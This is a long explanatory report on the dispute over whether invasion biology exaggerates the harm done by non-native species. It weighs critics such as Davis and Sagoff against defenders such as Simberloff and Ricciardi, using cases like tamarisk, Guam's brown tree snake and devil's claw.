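# Does invasion biology exaggerate the harm done by non-native species?

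## Invasion biology, its terms and how the dispute began

Invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies species people have moved to places where they did not live before. Its researchers study how these species travel, which ones survive and spread, how they affect the plants and animals already present, and what managers can do about those effects. In the field's best-known cases, ships brought rats, cats and snakes to oceanic islands, where they wiped out birds that lived nowhere else. Since the 1990s, some ecologists, philosophers and journalists have objected that invasion biologists generalize from such disasters, hold a species' foreign origin against it, and so exaggerate the harm that non-native species do as a group. Invasion biologists answer that the harm is real, that it is often delayed and hard to reverse, and that the critics attack views few researchers hold. The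 two sides disagree about evidence, values and, to a surprising extent, terminology.

### Native and non-native

A species is native to a region if it got there without human transport, and non-native if people moved it there, on purpose or by accident. "Alien", "exotic" and "introduced" mean the same as "non-native". *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020), an overview by 23 researchers in the field, adds that human action carried the non-native species over a barrier, such as an ocean, that had kept it out.

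Whether a species is native depends much more on how it arrived than on when. The Botanical Society of Britain and Ireland (BSBI) treats a plant as native if it survived the last ice age there or has arrived since without human help. So a seed that blows across the Channel next year could still found a native population. But a non-native species stays non-native however long it remains. Ismael Soto, an ecologist at the University of South Bohemia, told The Wildlife Society that by definition a non-native species should never become native.

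Under the rule, the collared dove is native to England because it spread across Europe by itself in the twentieth century and began to nest in England in 1955. It is non-native in Florida because the population there descends from cage birds that escaped in the Bahamas in the 1970s.

Some species are hard to classify as native or alien. Horses evolved in North America and died out there before the Spanish brought them back, so ecologists can reasonably use either term. Preston (2009), in *The terms 'native' and 'alien'*, accepts that such cases exist but holds that many species are easy to classify, and that the two terms describe how a species arrived, not its value to conservation. Chew and Hamilton (2011), in *The Rise and Fall of Biotic Nativeness*, go much further, calling nativeness "theoretically weak and internally inconsistent" and arguing that it lets people mistake their own wishes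 for a fact about where a species belongs. Hard cases aren't enough to establish all this, since nobody doubts how cane toads reached Australia. Chew and Hamilton's worry about belonging is harder to dismiss, because "native" sounds like a compliment and readers can easily mistake a fact about how a species arrived for a judgment of its worth.

### Two meanings of "invasive"

An established species is a non-native species that maintains a wild population without further introductions. Ecologists largely agree on this definition but disagree about "invasive", for which Soto counts more than 25 definitions.

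Most of the disagreement is over whether "invasive" refers to spread or to harm. Soto, Balzani and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, reserve the term for established populations that are spreading rapidly or have recently done so, whatever their effects. International policy mostly defines it by harm. Pyšek and colleagues report that the World Trade Organization, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) and the Convention on Biological Diversity apply it only to non-native species that damage the environment, the economy or health. The United States government also defined the term by harm in a 1999 executive order, but included species that are likely to cause harm as well as those that already do.

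Whether a species counts as invasive can depend on whether the term is defined by harm or by spread. The Asiatic clam *Potamocorbula amurensis* has hardly spread despite ample opportunity, yet it is the likely cause of a steep fall in San Francisco Bay's zooplankton, the small drifting animals that many fish eat. It is clearly invasive under the definition based on harm but barely qualifies under the one based on spread. The reverse is true of the freshwater jellyfish *Craspedacusta sowerbyi*, which has colonized much of the world without substantial ecological effects.

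Both animals are examples from Ricciardi and Cohen's *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007), which tested whether the two were exceptions. Ricciardi and Cohen collected rates of spread for 67 non-native species and ranked each species' worst recorded effect on native populations from 0, for no demonstrable harm, to 7, for declines of more than 80 percent in at least two native species in several regions. The correlation between average rate of spread and rank of harm was –0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or –1 a perfect one. They acknowledge that they could not match a species' spread and its effects within the same region, and that they left out changes to soils, food webs and local economies. Still, if fast spreaders were generally the harmful ones, some correlation should have appeared. They concluded that scientists should stop using "invasive"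 to imply harm. Ricciardi has since become one of the field's firmest defenders, so this criticism does not come only from the field's opponents.

Defining "invasive" by harm causes another problem. *Logical fallacies and invasion biology* (2018) points out that if "invasive" means harmful, no invasive species can turn out to be beneficial, and scientists who disagree about benefits may be talking about different sets of species. "Invasive species are harmful" becomes true by definition and gives no information about non-native species in general. For this reason, *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (2024) drops the word "invasive" and treats establishment and spread separately from impact.

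Law and policy mostly define invasive species by the harm they do, so in this report "invasive species" means an established non-native species that spreads and does harm, except where a researcher uses the term differently. "Impact" is a more neutral term for a measurable change that a species causes. A mussel that filters a murky lake until the water is clear has had an impact, but whether it has done harm depends on what lived in the murky water and who cares about it.

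### The stages of an invasion

Ecologists divide an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment, spread and impact. Transport takes a species out of its native range. Introduction puts it into new surroundings, whether someone releases it, it escapes from a garden or cage, or it crawls out of a shipping container. To become established, it must survive and breed there. To spread, its descendants must reach new ground and breed there too. A species can fail at any of these points, and many do. Of the 971 bird species that people introduced to new regions between 1500 and 2000, 37 percent became established, according to records cited by Pyšek and colleagues.

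The odds of the later steps are less certain. According to the tens rule, an old rule of thumb, about one in ten established species becomes a pest. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in their notes to a reissue of the field's founding book, call the rule a hypothesis and add that for many groups researchers have only a vague idea of how many species have become established. For plants, Pyšek and colleagues count about 14,000 species established somewhere outside their native range and about 2,500 invasive ones, which is nearer one in six. Any such fraction depends on who classified the species as invasive and what criteria they used.

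Non-native species seldom spread at a steady pace. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025), in *The spread of non‐native species*, describe how a population typically hardly expands at first, then advances rapidly, and slows as the suitable habitat fills up. The pace also varies within a single species. House sparrows advanced by an average of 17 kilometres a year in the United States and 28 in Europe, while in Australia the rate ranged from 6 to more than 100. A species that looks harmless in one place, or in its first decades, may therefore behave quite differently elsewhere or later.

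The brown tree snake went through all five stages on Guam, in the western Pacific. It probably arrived soon after the Second World War as a stowaway in military cargo from the islands north of New Guinea. It got ashore and bred in forests full of birds that had evolved without any such predator. By the late 1960s it had spread from the south of the island to the northern end, and the birds disappeared in the same order. The ecologist Julie Savidge, who worked this out in the 1980s, also examined pesticides and disease and found that neither fitted the pattern. Guam lost most of its native forest birds, including the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else and is now extinct.

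Critics of invasion biology accept cases like this. The ecologist Dov Sax told The New York Times (2008) that he hated "the 'exotics are evil' bit, because it's so unscientific", yet he agrees that some introduced species have driven native ones extinct. He argues that the cause is far more often a predator than a competitor, and the bird-eating snake on Guam fits that pattern. The disagreement is over how much anyone should infer from Guam about the thousands of other species people have moved.

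Very few people would put the ring-necked pheasant in the same class. Americans brought it from Asia in the later nineteenth century as a game bird, and it is now the state bird of South Dakota. It was one of many such introductions. *Unnatural Selection*, a history dissertation at Columbia University, describes an American movement that, after the Civil War, set out to create lasting wild populations of foreign animals and released millions of individuals from dozens of species. Government bodies such as the US Fish Commission took part alongside private enthusiasts. The pheasant established itself and spread widely, so an ecologist who defines "invasive" by spread could apply the word to it. It has also done some harm. In Illinois, pheasant hens have laid their eggs in the nests of prairie chickens, a native bird in decline. A species can still have an impact when people welcome it, because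 their welcome depends on what they want from it as well as on what it does.

### From British botany to a global field

The distinction between native and non-native species is much older than the worry about invasions. The English botanist John Henslow outlined the idea of nativeness in 1835. He and his successors only wanted to decide which plants to list as truly British and which to set aside as products of gardens and trade. By the late 1840s botanists had borrowed the words "native" and "alien" from the common law, where an alien was a person born outside the monarch's allegiance, who had fewer rights than a native subject. Hewett Cottrell Watson, who did most to fix the vocabulary, also used "denizen", the legal word for a foreigner to whom the crown had granted some of a subject's rights. The terms' origin in citizenship law doesn't show that a botanist who uses them today means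 anything political by them, though critics have stressed it.

Over the next century, naturalists studied the subject but did not form a discipline around it. Chew, a historian of biology at Arizona State University and a critic of invasion biology, has traced more than twenty naturalists of the eighteenth, nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who tried to make sense of the human redistribution of species. Most treated it as a sideline, and many did not know that others had studied it before them. They did not agree on whether anyone should intervene.

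Invasion biologists usually name Charles Elton's *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) as their founding text. Elton, an Oxford ecologist who had first written about introduced species in 1925, developed the book from a series of radio talks. He argued that human transport was mixing animals and plants that oceans and mountains had kept apart for millions of years, and that the results could be violent. He also proposed that communities with more species resist invasion better because they leave fewer opportunities for newcomers. Studies of small plots tend to support this idea, but studies of large regions tend to find that the places with the most native species also have the most non-native ones.

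Invasion biology took time to become a field after Elton's book. In the 1980s SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, organized a research programme on invasions that drew in ecologists from many countries. From the 1990s, according to Soto and colleagues, the number of publications grew exponentially. In the same period, governments began signing the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened in 1992. They agreed, as far as possible and appropriate, to keep out, control or eradicate alien species that threaten ecosystems, habitats or other species. Both sides of the later dispute can find support in that clause. It covers only species that pose a threat, as the critics would wish, but it also includes prevention, which means judging a species before it has had the chance to do any damage.

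By the end of the decade, newspapers were covering the subject. In *Biological invaders in inland waters*, Gherardi (2007) recalls the media featuring an "invader of the week" and notes that many nations and the IUCN came to rank the effects of some introduced species among the world's most serious conservation problems.

### The dispute

As invasion biology gained attention, it also drew criticism. Peretti (1998) argued in *Nativism and Nature* that nativist trends in conservation biology had biased environmentalists against alien species, on questionable scientific grounds. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2001) complained in *Non-Indigenous Species and Ecological Explanation* that ecologists did not use even their basic terms consistently. She was writing after two decades of what she called a "massive campaign" against non-native species in the United States.

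The first sustained exchange among ecologists came in 2004 and 2005, when James Brown and Dov Sax asked colleagues to keep their dislike of introduced species separate from their science, and a group of invasion biologists replied. In 2005 the philosopher Mark Sagoff also questioned whether non-native species threaten the natural environment, and the ecologist Daniel Simberloff answered that they do. The argument reached a far larger audience in June 2011, when nineteen ecologists urged readers of the journal *Nature* to judge species by their effects instead of their origins, and 141 scientists signed a letter objecting. The tone worsened between 2017 and 2019, as some invasion biologists accused critics of denialism and the critics objected to the label.

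Since then the two sides have moved closer on at least one point. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, a 2026 article from within the field, treats it as widely accepted that lasting problems come from what a species does after its introduction, not from non-native status alone. It also concedes that the opposite view prevailed in invasion science and management until the early twenty-first century, and so grants a good part of what the critics had been asking for.

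A species' origin might not be a harm in itself but could still be useful evidence of harm to come, if non-native species do damage more often than native ones. Critics and defenders of the field interpret the record of extinctions differently, and they disagree about whether a region that has gained more species than it has lost is worse off. They also disagree about how far to trust the studies. *Defining the Impact of Non-Native Species* (2014) reports that there are no quantitative data on the effects of the vast majority of non-native species. This gap is compatible both with critics' suspicion that researchers picked the worst cases to study and with defenders' suspicion that a lot of damage has gone unnoticed.

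Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Ecologists could measure every effect of the pheasant and still differ over whether to weigh hunters' pleasure against the losses of prairie chickens. Managers have to decide how much evidence to wait for when they might remove a few dozen snakes in the first year but have no hope of removing a million later. People also disagree about whether the language of invasion and war distorts judgement or merely gets attention. When somebody doubts the field's warnings, the two sides often differ over whether that person has rejected the evidence or weighed it by different values.

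## The critics' case: judge species by what they do

The best-known statement of the critics' case is a June 2011 essay in *Nature* by Mark Davis, a biologist at Macalester College in Minnesota, and eighteen other ecologists. They made several claims, without new data, about what "native" means, how good the evidence of harm is and how managers spend their money. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

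### The argument of 2011

Davis and his co-authors begin by arguing that land managers learn little from knowing that a species is native. Nativeness describes how a species reached a place, not whether it is well suited to the place or benefits its neighbours. Their example is the mountain pine beetle, a native of North America that was suspected, when they wrote, of killing more of the continent's trees than any other insect. The beetle shows that native species can be harmful, but one example can't settle whether native or non-native species do damage more often. Kuebbing, Simberloff and Lockwood, in *Species Origins DO Matter!*, object that history has biological consequences, because a non-native species arrives among organisms with which it shares no evolutionary past.

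The critics also argue that little data supports much of the alarm. Davis and his co-authors say this about the familiar claim that invaders are the second-greatest threat to endangered species. Sagoff, in *Do Non-Native Species Threaten the Natural Environment?* (2005), says it about the alarm over purple loosestrife, a wetland flower that the Chicago Botanic Garden listed among the worst weeds of natural areas. He cites Hager and McCoy, who traced the history of loosestrife control in North America and found that people had assumed the plant was a problem without checking. He also cites a paper that argues the opposite, but if ecologists were still disagreeing about the plant's effects after years of control work, that work had begun on weak evidence.

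In their 2011 essay, Davis and his co-authors also discuss the money spent on eradication. Of 30 plant eradications planned in the Galápagos Islands since 1996, only four had succeeded. They think such efforts often aim at something impossible, because climate change, nitrogen pollution, cities and new land uses have altered the places managers hope to restore. Many places now hold mixtures of long-established species and newcomers that never lived together before, which ecologists call novel ecosystems. Davis and his co-authors want managers to work with these mixtures and to set priorities by each species' effects on biodiversity, human health, economies and the services that ecosystems provide.

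The critics accept that some introduced species have caused extinctions. They blame avian malaria, which probably reached Hawaii with imported song and game birds in the early 1900s, for killing off more than half of the islands' native bird species. They also accept that zebra mussels have cost American power companies and water utilities hundreds of millions of dollars by clogging pipes. They don't want conservationists to stop fighting serious problems, or governments to stop keeping out species that could do harm.

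Support for border controls complicates the advice to judge species by what they do. A customs inspector can't measure the effects of a species in a country it hasn't entered, so she has to rely on something else, such as its record in other countries, its biology or simply the fact that it is foreign. Davis and his co-authors acknowledge that a harmless newcomer may do damage later, but they answer that a native species may too, especially where the environment is changing fast. That is true, but nobody can turn a native species away at the border, so the warning about later damage is more useful for newcomers.

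### Devil's claw and honeysuckle

Devil's claw is the essay's plainest example of wasted effort. The plant came to Australia from Mexico in the nineteenth century, probably as a garden curiosity. For twenty years, park staff and hundreds of volunteers dug it up by hand along 60 kilometres of creek bed in Gregory National Park, in the Northern Territory. It still grew there in 2011 and was abundant on neighbouring cattle stations. Davis and his co-authors found little evidence that it reduced biodiversity or altered nutrient cycling. They relied on a paper whose lead author, Mark Gardener, also co-wrote the essay, and they gave no comparison between the weeded creek and an unweeded one. Devil's claw might have had little effect partly because people kept pulling it out. Even so, twenty years of digging is a lot of work to control a plant that nobody has shown to have much effect.

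Davis and his co-authors go further with honeysuckle, arguing that it does good. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Agriculture planted several non-native honeysuckles to reclaim damaged land and improve bird habitat. In the 1990s, they say, the same department declared several species harmful and banned their sale in more than 25 states. They cite research in Pennsylvania, where places with more non-native honeysuckle had more native bird species, and animals spread the seeds of native berry plants more successfully where honeysuckle was abundant.

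The result makes sense because honeysuckle berries feed birds, but the essay reports only a correlation. Birds and honeysuckle might both do well in the same places for other reasons. Cassini's *A review of the critics of invasion biology* (2020) lists this kind of mistake among the field's faults, where researchers see a newcomer spread while native species decline and conclude that the first caused the second. Critics need to apply the same caution to evidence of benefits. A bird count also doesn't measure any effect honeysuckle has on the plants beneath it.

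### Tamarisk

The essay's most detailed example is tamarisk, a group of shrubs from Eurasia and Africa that Americans planted in the nineteenth century, first in gardens and later to shade desert farms. When water ran short in parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Texas in the 1930s, people blamed tamarisk. A campaign to destroy the shrubs with herbicides and bulldozers began in 1942 and was still going seventy years later. Davis and his co-authors reply that tamarisk uses water at about the same rate as native plants, survives along rivers where human control of the water has destroyed native trees, and is the preferred nesting habitat of the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher. They say Congress authorized US$80 million for tamarisk control and eradication between 2005 and 2009.

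The $80 million matches the total that the U.S. Congress authorized in the *Salt Cedar and Russian Olive Control Demonstration Act* (2006), though the years differ slightly. "Salt cedar" is another name for tamarisk. The text on Justia, a legal database, authorizes $20 million for fiscal 2006 and $15 million for each year from 2007 to 2010. More importantly, authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. In the scientific review that the law required, *Saltcedar and Russian Olive Control Demonstration Act Science Assessment*, Shafroth, Brown and Merritt (2010) still described the demonstration projects as future work, "should funds be appropriated". The $80 million therefore shows how seriously Congress took tamarisk, but the critics can't count it as money wasted.

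Later research largely supports the critics on tamarisk's water use. The U.S. Geological Survey's *The Transformation of Dryland Rivers* (2021) reports that recent studies have consistently found tamarisk using about the same amount as many native woody plants, or less. It gives averages of 800 millimetres a year for tamarisk, 1,000 for Frémont's cottonwood and 1,400 for Goodding's black willow. *A water hog redeemed*, in High Country News, gives the Geological Survey's estimate for one tamarisk as 32 gallons a day, about the same as for native cottonwoods and willows. The popular press had for years repeated a figure of 200 gallons. Hultine and Bush (2011) summarize several reports that the water people could save by removing plants like tamarisk is "at best, limited". However, tamarisk has deep roots and can grow farther from the river than cottonwood or willow, so in some places its spread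 may slightly increase total water use by plants.

The evidence on wildlife is more mixed. Tamarisk dominates many of the flycatcher's breeding sites, but the U.S. Geological Survey says the bird will also nest in native or mixed stands if the ground is wet, so "preferred" may be too strong. Pure stands of tamarisk hold fewer insects and spiders than mixed stands and can be dangerously hot for some birds. Mixed stands support more biodiversity than purely native ones. Fire is a drawback wherever the shrub grows, because tamarisk burns more readily than cottonwood or willow and recovers better afterwards, in riverside woods where wildfires used to be rare.

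Efforts to control tamarisk have also done harm. From 2001 the US government released an Asian leaf beetle in six states to strip the shrubs of their leaves. Scientists expected the beetle to spread a few miles a year and thought the length of southern nights would keep it out of the flycatcher's range. But it could move about 25 miles a year, and it evolved to complete its life cycle farther south. Flycatchers now abandon more nests where beetles have eaten the leaves around them. Where tamarisk dies or workers remove it, other non-native plants are often the first to grow back.

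So the critics were right that managers had blamed tamarisk for a water loss it mostly didn't cause, though they said too little about fire. It's less clear that tamarisk shows the danger of judging species by origin. Americans had welcomed the foreign plant until they believed it was depleting their rivers, so the complaints of the 1930s were about its effects, even though people were mistaken about what those effects were. Nagler and Quigley (2013), in *Tamarisk*, describe how a single paper that stressed the plant's "unparalleled aggressiveness" then guided riverside restoration for a decade. Better measurements corrected the mistake, though hostility to a foreign plant may have made it easier to believe.

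### Sagoff's charge of circularity

Sagoff thinks the problem starts with the definition of harm, before anyone measures anything. If an ecologist counts every significant change that a non-native species causes as harm, then "non-native species harm ecosystems" is true by definition, whatever those changes are. "Invasive species are harmful" is a tautology in the same way when "invasive" means harmful.

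Sagoff argues that ecologists have built the same mistake into other terms. Some define "biodiversity" to exclude introduced species. On that definition, a newcomer can reduce biodiversity by displacing a native species, but it can never add to biodiversity, even if it displaces nothing. He compares this to antiquarians who define "housing" in an old city to exclude anything built after 1950, and then complain that new apartment blocks threaten the housing. Ecosystem "integrity" scores can have the same flaw if the mere presence of a foreign species lowers them. Parker, Simberloff and other ecologists had already warned in 1999 that using such scores to measure an invader's impact could be circular.

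Sagoff proposes defining harm without mentioning origin, choosing ecosystems at random, and then testing whether non-native species cause more harm than native ones. He doubts they would. He imagines one group of ecologists using historical records to list the native and non-native species at a site, while a second group studies the living organisms without knowing the history. The second group, he says, couldn't tell which list was the native one. He concludes that the damage attributed to non-native species follows from how ecologists define their terms, not from anything those species have done.

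This last step doesn't work. An ecologist who visited Guam without knowing its history would find a forest with snakes and few birds, and might see no sign that birds had once filled it. The loss would still have occurred, and she would need historical evidence to discover it, but not a definition that counts foreign species as harmful. Sagoff himself allows that introduced predators have caused extinctions on islands and in lakes, and that society regards extinction as harm. His objection is much stronger against indexes of integrity and definitions of biodiversity, where the reasoning really is circular.

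In a 2005 reply in the same journal, Simberloff argued that researchers had demonstrated major effects of non-native species, including extinctions on islands and continents, and that the public had judged those effects harmful. If he is right, people outside the field recognize the harm too, so it doesn't come from a definition. He added that introduced plants transform whole ecosystems more often than introduced animals do, although animals get more attention. He also argued that biologists had become much better at predicting which introductions would cause damage. Sagoff had dismissed such predictions as unreliable and warned that without them, regulators would have to treat every foreign species as a suspect.

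Ricciardi and Ryan (2018), in *Invasive species denialism revisited*, answer the charge of tautology in a similar way, by citing studies that find differences between the two groups in their traits and in the damage they do. They also say that ecologists recognize many invasions as innocuous, at least for now. An ecologist who defined harm as any change a newcomer makes could call an invasion innocuous only if it changed nothing.

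Simberloff had gone further in an earlier paper, calling it a red herring to say that invasion biologists think introduced species are generically bad. He wrote that only some people with an extreme aesthetic preference for native species believed that, and that invasion biologists did not. *Logical fallacies and invasion biology* contrasts this with a survey by Young and Larson of 422 invasion biologists who had reviewed papers for the field's main journal. In the survey, 37 percent agreed that "exotics are an unnatural, undesirable component of the biota and environment", and 34 percent disagreed. So Simberloff's description fits a good part of the field but not all of it. The critics were responding to a view that some invasion biologists did hold, though they were wrong if they attributed it to all of them.

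### Hard cases of nativeness

Managers who treat native and non-native species differently need to be able to tell them apart, and the dingo shows one difficulty in doing so. People brought it to Australia about 4,000 years ago, so under the usual rule it will always be non-native. Cassini reports an argument by Carthey and Banks that this can't be right for ever. The prey of a new predator must either die out or adapt, and once the survivors have adapted, the predator is no longer new to them. Better evidence about how the dingo arrived wouldn't settle whether "native" should describe its arrival or its present relations with the animals around it. A manager worried about prey that haven't adapted to a predator has good reason to care about those present relations.

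Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. People brought at least 157 plant species there between about 4000 BC and 500 years ago, and botanists have classified them both as native and as non-native, partly because they have used different rules. Under the BSBI's rule, a weed that came with the first farmers is non-native. According to *Logical fallacies and invasion biology*, other writers count anything that arrived before recorded history as native, which would include the weed.

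Researchers don't know whether pike are native to Ireland. Managers killed pike to protect native brown trout because they believed people had introduced the pike in the Middle Ages. A genetic study then found two lineages, one of which seems to have reached Ireland about 4,000 years ago, perhaps without human help. Another researcher replied that people could have carried both. The answer depends partly on whether Neolithic people could transport live fish across the sea, which may be impossible to establish. Ecologists call species of uncertain origin cryptogenic. If policy depends on origin, managers have no clear basis for deciding how to treat these species.

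The rule easily classifies species that move with a warming climate, but these species raise a different problem. A butterfly that flies north to a meadow as the weather warms is native because it arrived without human transport. If a truck carries the same butterfly there, it is non-native, although it eats the same plants and lays the same eggs. Critics can fairly say that a manager can no longer learn anything about the butterfly's effects from the label. Thompson and Davis, whom Cassini cites, go further and argue that climate, nutrients and disturbance are changing everywhere, so every species now lives in a partly new environment and the distinction means less and less. But coping with a new climate is different from coping with new species, and a bird on a warming island may tolerate the heat and still have no defence against a snake.

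Because of such cases, *Strangers in a Strange Land* (2001) treats "native" and "exotic" as what philosophers call cluster concepts. A native species typically has several features, but none of them is essential or enough by itself. Chew and Hamilton go further and call the word "native" "uninformative, even deceptive". Chew and the plant ecologist Julie Stromberg, who both signed the 2011 essay, told ASU News, in *Ecology biased against non-native species?*, that judging whether a species belongs somewhere takes more than finding out how and when it arrived. Most invasion biologists could agree, but they would add that this history is still worth knowing because it can help explain why local animals don't flee from a new predator.

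Pereyra (2019) used the difficulty of drawing native ranges to question invasion biology as a whole. *Invasion biology and uncertainty in native range definitions* (2020), a published reply, breaks his argument into four steps: the definition of nativeness is unclear, so the concept is unclear, so the concept of non-nativeness is unclear too, and so a discipline that depends on it is open to question. The reply rejects every step and every inference between them, and accuses Pereyra of choosing misleading examples and citing sources incorrectly.

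At least one of the links looks weak because, as Preston pointed out, many species are easy to classify despite the hard cases. Researchers can ask what the brown tree snake did to Guam without first deciding whether the dingo is native. The hard cases are a stronger objection to policy. Pike eat trout whether or not they are native, so if a government protects native pike and kills non-native ones, its decision may depend on a fact nobody can discover rather than on what the pike do.

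### Reform or abolition

The critics don't all want the same thing. Davis and his eighteen co-authors would keep border controls and campaigns against damaging species, and would spend less on the rest. Sagoff would fully fund the agencies that protect human health and farming, where people know what counts as damage. He accepts that aesthetic, ethical or spiritual values may also justify protecting wild places from introduced species, but objects when biologists present those values as findings of science. Both positions leave plenty of work for people who study introduced species. Theodoropoulos takes a more extreme position. Ricciardi and Ryan list his 2003 book attacking the field among the works that dismiss it as a pseudoscience or simply as bad ecology, a view that gives no reason to reform it.

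Valéry, Fritz and Lefeuvre, in *Another call for the end of invasion biology* (2013), also want the field to end, but because they think it is too narrow. They define an invasion as a species quickly becoming dominant, regardless of its origin or whether it does harm, so native species can invade too. In eastern Oregon, forests of western juniper, a native tree, grew from 456,000 hectares in 1936 to 2.2 million in 1988, because grazing, roads and firefighters had suppressed the fires that used to limit its spread. The black vulture, native to the Americas, has multiplied with the help of rubbish dumps and roadkill, and drives other scavengers away from carcasses.

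Their best example is the little fire ant, which has spread from Central and South America to Florida, West Africa, Israel and many Pacific islands. Genetic studies traced these foreign populations to ants that had already taken over disturbed land in their native range. The ants had adapted to human disturbance before people carried them abroad, and this gave them the same advantage in both places. Valéry and colleagues conclude that invasion biology does not study a distinct process. They would make it part of a broader field that Davis proposed in 2009, the ecology of species redistribution, which would cover all species that are moving, whether because of shipping, farming or a warmer climate. Davis has therefore argued both for changing conservation priorities and for absorbing invasion biology into a wider field.

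The ant and the juniper show that native and non-native species can become dominant in much the same way. This gives the people who study them good reason to read each other's work, but it gives managers less reason to stop asking where a species came from, because the remedies differ. Cargo inspections can keep the fire ant off an island it hasn't reached. They couldn't have helped with the juniper, which was already in Oregon, where land managers would do better to let more fires burn.

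## The invasion biologists' case: introductions are a distinct risk

Invasion biologists can accept that many introduced species do little harm and still defend their focus on them, because their argument is about risk. People now move species in ways that don't happen naturally, the species already there haven't encountered the new arrivals before, and introduced species can rarely be eradicated once they have spread widely. There would therefore be reason to watch all of them, at least for a while, even if only a minority do serious damage.

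### Faster, farther and in greater numbers

Species moved around long before people carried them. Jacquelyn Gill, who studies the ecosystems of the distant past, points out in *Why I was not one of the 141 scientists who objected* (2011) that every species in Hawaii was once an invader. Some critics go further than she does and conclude from the fossil record that modern introductions are nothing new and need no special concern. Richardson and Ricciardi, in *Misleading criticisms of invasion science* (2013), answer that organisms now spread "faster, farther and in greater numbers than ever before", along routes that have no natural equivalent.

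A small founding population easily dies out, so the number of arrivals matters. An insect that a storm blows to a remote island may arrive alone, while a ship can empty thousands of tiny animals out of its ballast tanks and come back with more. Ecologists use the term "propagule pressure" for how often people introduce a species to a place, combined with how many individuals they bring each time.

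People can also reduce propagule pressure, whereas they can't reduce storms. Simberloff, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Impacts of biological invasions*, report that ships bound for freshwater ports can cut the freshwater zooplankton in their tanks by 99 percent by exchanging ballast water in mid-ocean. They also compare mammals in Europe and New Zealand. Non-native mammals established themselves at similar rates in both places through the nineteenth century, but New Zealand gained no more after public attitudes shifted and the country adopted strict controls. Because attitudes and controls changed together, we can't attribute the whole effect to the controls, but either way New Zealanders slowed the arrivals by changing their behavior.

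### Species with no shared history

The most important part of the argument is that a species from another continent has not evolved alongside the species it meets. Species that have lived together for thousands of generations have adapted to one another. Prey animals recognize local predators, plants have defences against local insects, and each species has its own parasites and diseases. The residents may have no defence against an introduced species, as the birds of Guam had none against the brown tree snake. The introduced species may also have left its own enemies behind, which ecologists call enemy release.

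An introduced species may also do something that no native species does. For example, the parts of North America that glaciers once covered had no native earthworms. Simberloff and colleagues report that introduced worms there have depleted the soil's organic matter, helped non-native plants invade and contributed to the loss of rare native species.

Some species also behave differently outside their native range. Richardson and Ricciardi cite a study of the knapweed *Acroptilon repens*, which has a greater effect on neighbouring native plants where people have introduced it than where it is native. This comparison of a species with itself is useful evidence. If introduced species did more harm only because people tend to move aggressive ones, the knapweed should be just as aggressive in its native range.

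Richardson and Ricciardi argue that the more "alien" a species is to the community it joins, the more likely it is to be disruptive. On this view, a rat on an island that has never had land mammals is a bigger worry than a fish that somebody carries to the next river. The butterfly that travels north by truck may already share a history with most of the species in its new meadow, so an invasion biologist can accept that calling it non-native exaggerates the risk. The risk from human transport comes from how often it brings together species with no shared history.

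The evidence for the mechanism is uneven. Cassini reviews several tests of enemy release and finds them inconclusive. Simberloff and colleagues acknowledge that literature reviews often find no large or consistent difference between native and introduced plants in their traits or effects on the soil. They explain that the effects depend on the ecosystem as well as the plant. That's plausible, but it means managers can use the missing history to explain why a disaster is possible, not to predict how often one will happen. The missing history can also harm the introduced species, which may have no defence against local predators and diseases. This may be one reason why most of the bird species that people have introduced to new regions never became established.

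### Getting rid of an established species

An introduced population keeps breeding after introductions stop, whereas pollution in a river usually declines once a factory stops releasing it. Divers found the Pacific seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* early in both California and the Mediterranean, when it grew in small patches. According to Simberloff and colleagues, Californians began a US$7 million eradication within six months and finished it in two years. Mediterranean countries delayed for several years while the seaweed spread over thousands of hectares, and existing methods can no longer eradicate it. In New Zealand, removing an introduced plant population early costs on average a fortieth of what it costs to attempt removal once the plant is widespread.

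Simberloff and colleagues also report that 86 percent of more than 1,000 attempted eradications succeeded, but this doesn't show that introductions are generally reversible. Cassini cites a count of 911 successful eradications, of which only 2.9 percent, or about 26, were not on islands. Managers also tend to attempt eradications they think they can achieve, so the success rate leaves out populations that nobody has tried to remove. Rats can often be removed from a small island, but the case for treating introductions as irreversible rests mainly on species like weeds that have spread across a continent, which usually can't be removed.

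Simberloff and colleagues therefore want the strictest caution before a species arrives. If prevention fails, they want managers to find the newcomer quickly and remove it if they can, with long-term control as the last resort. They add that early removal is safer because a recent arrival hasn't yet become important to the species around it. For populations that have been present for a long time, they want case-by-case decisions based on the best evidence about the species' impact and the effects of removing it. Their advice on these populations is close to that of Davis and his co-authors.

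### The letters of July 2011

*Nature* printed four letters in reply to Davis and his co-authors on 7 July 2011. Simberloff wrote the best known, *Non-natives* (2011), on behalf of 141 scientists, including himself. He accused the critics of attacking two straw men. The first was that ecologists oppose non-native species as such. Simberloff replied that most oppose only those that threaten ecosystems, habitats or other species, and that managers already set priorities by impact because money is short. The second was that invasion biologists ignore benefits. He wrote that they know many introduced species provide food and timber or curtail erosion, and that nobody tries to eradicate wheat, for example.

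Wheat is an easy example because it mostly grows where farmers sow it. Davis and his co-authors had complained about attempts to destroy devil's claw and tamarisk, which grow wild. Simberloff's more serious objection was that harm may take decades to appear, so calling a recent arrival harmless can lead to bad decisions.

Manuel Lerdau and Jacob Wickham objected that the critics had set an unrealistically high bar for managers. Studies of a species' impact can take years, and control is often easier and cheaper soon after somebody detects it. They suggested that managers meanwhile look at four things that make a newcomer more likely to invade and cause disruption:

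- how fast it reproduces
- how well it disperses
- how closely its preferred food at home is related to something abundant in the new region
- how distantly its predators and diseases at home are related to those in the new region

Their example was the red turpentine beetle. In North America it attacks only trees that are already weak, but in China it kills healthy ones. Chinese pines are closely related to the pines it eats at home, and China lacks predators and diseases similar to those that attack the beetle in North America.

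Non-native status is not one of the four factors, so a critic who wants to judge species by their biology could use the list too. The last two factors apply the argument about evolutionary history to particular cases. The first two seem better at predicting spread than harm, since Ricciardi and Cohen had found almost no correlation between how fast species spread and how much damage they did.

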